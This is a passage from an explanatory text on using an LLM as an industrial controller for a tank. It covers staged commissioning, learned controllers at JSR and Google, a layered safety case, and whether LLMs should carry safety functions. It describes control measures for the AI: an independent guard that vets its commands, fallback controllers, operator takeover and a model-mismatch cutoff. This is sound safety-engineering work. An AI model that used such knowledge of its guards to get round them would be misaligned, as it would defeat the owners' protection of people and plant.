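Engineers usually bring a new controller into service in stages, and an LLM can follow the same route:

1. In *virtual commissioning*, the real control program runs against the twin. For the tank, engineers can simulate a blocked outlet hundreds of times and check that the guard closes the valve on each occasion.
2. In a *factory acceptance test*, the customer watches the actual control cabinet respond to simulated signals at the supplier's works. This can reveal a wrongly wired input or a PLC that runs too slowly.
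3. In a *site acceptance test*, engineers test the installed system with its real instruments and valves. For the tank, this is when they can measure the effective cross-section and the valve's closing time.
4. In advisory operation, the LLM proposes inflows while operators or an ordinary controller continue to run the tank.
5. The LLM then takes control within narrow limits, which the owner can widen as evidence accumulates.

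The agencies' advice is similar. CISA recommends starting with quick, simple tests, then testing on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in the live plant.

ISO/IEC adds that engineers must validate simulation tools before using them to approve an AI system. They should show that the tools suit the purpose, can reveal faults, contain no errors, and reproduce real measurements closely enough. A site test is still necessary because it can reveal hardware delays and hazards that nobody thought to simulate. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, a robot arm for catching space debris. Some of its 20 requirements appeared satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware on a test rig.

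Advisory operation is useful, but it never shows where a series of the LLM's own commands would lead, because the operators' commands determine the next level. It is also hard to supervise. At one proposal a minute, the LLM makes 1,440 a day, and an operator who has to approve each one will soon stop reading them. It would be better to log every proposal and have an engineer review those that the guard rejected or that differed greatly from the operators' commands.

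### Learned controllers in working plants

Learned controllers already run some industrial equipment. In early 2022, a controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa operated a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that staff had previously set by hand. It had learned on a plant simulator through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves through trial and reward. The plant adopted it for regular use in 2023, after about a year of operation.

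By the failure-free bound, 35 days without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one every 12 days. A full year without a failure would rule out rates above about one every four months. This is good evidence that the controller is useful, but far too little for a safety function.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2018 how it safeguarded AI control of cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best combination that met safety constraints written by the data-centre operators. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and the cooling returned to ordinary automatic control if the AI left its permitted range. An earlier version had only made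 recommendations, which people carried out. The automatic version saved about 30% of cooling energy on average.

Neither company published a formal proof about its neural network. DeepMind relied on fixed limits, fallback controls and gradual introduction, all of which would work with other controllers. Neither system was a language model. Each produced a few numbers for one narrow task, so its success provides little evidence about how an LLM would behave when it reads a long alarm log and improvises a recovery.

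### A safety case for the tank

Owners can combine the evidence in a *safety case*, which IEC describes as a clear and defensible argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets the standard's requirements where it will operate. A simple safety case for the tank has three claims.

The first claim is that the tank will not overflow more than once in 2,000 years. The evidence is the yearly tests of the separate switch and shut-off valve, the proof of the guard, a model checker's proof that the PLC program implements the guard correctly, and measurements of the tank and valve. This claim does not rely on results from running the LLM.

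The second claim is that the tank will keep its pump supplied in at least 99.9% of shifts. This is a performance claim, so simulations can support it. The owner needs 2,995 passed shifts on the twin, plus some paired shifts on the real tank. A few failures would interrupt production but would not endanger anyone, provided the pump has its own low-level cut-out.

The third is that the twin and the guard still describe the real tank. Software compares each measured rise in level with the predicted rise. If the difference exceeds the error allowed for in the guard's proof, the guard stops accepting commands from the LLM, and the simple feedback controller takes over with a lower maximum inflow until someone finds the cause.

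Dividing the case this way limits how much work a change creates:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the LLM | Twin tests, paired shifts, advisory period | Guard proof, PLC proof, safety-system tests |
| Edited prompt | The same as for a new version | The same as for a new version |
| New inlet valve | Valve measurements, guard proof until someone checks the new closing time, twin tests | PLC proof, if the program and its constants stay the same |
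| Edited guard program | PLC proof, acceptance tests of the guard | Measurements of the tank and valve |
| New high-level switch | Failure figures and tests for the old switch | Guard proof, PLC proof, twin tests |

Adding one priority to the prompt made Mistral almost stop heating the laboratory box, so an owner may be wrong to treat a prompt edit as a minor change.

### May a generative controller carry a safety function?

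Error rate is one reason to keep LLMs out of safety functions. Another is that if the same LLM sets the inflow and controls the shutoff, one misinterpretation can cause the hazard and disable the protection against it. A second LLM from another supplier would help, but it might rely on the same faulty gauge or make the same mistake. A float switch is a better safeguard for the tank. It is cheap, staff can test it in minutes, and an assessor understands how it fails.

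People who want to allow LLMs in some safety functions can reply that the numerical targets are less demanding than they look. Demonstrating a rate of $10^{-7}$ failures per hour takes thousands of years of testing, but an emergency function acts rarely, so its target is a probability of failure each time it is needed. By the failure-free bound, handling 598 test emergencies without a failure would support the tank's 0.5% target, and 29 would support the 10% upper limit of SIL 1. Process engineers often assume that a human operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about 10% of the time, so an LLM might compare well. However, realistic emergencies are hard to obtain for testing, and simulated ones are only as realistic as the digital twin that produces them.

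Simple switches also cannot detect some hazards, such as a small leak visible on camera or an early sign of a runaway reaction in dozens of readings. ISO/IEC's main reason for considering AI in safety functions is that it may offer new ways to reduce risk. An owner could get some of this benefit by letting the LLM trigger a shutdown but never prevent or delay one. The plant would then keep all its earlier protection even if the LLM missed a leak.

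However, this arrangement can cause false alarms. An LLM that checks the plant every minute makes about 526,000 decisions a year, so one false alarm per 100,000 decisions would cause about five unnecessary shutdowns a year. Restarting a large plant can be dangerous. It would be safer for the LLM to alert an operator first, with automatic shutdown allowed only if the false-alarm rate proves low enough. On present evidence, this is the most an owner could defend for an LLM in operation, and the required integrity level should still come entirely from equipment that works without the LLM.
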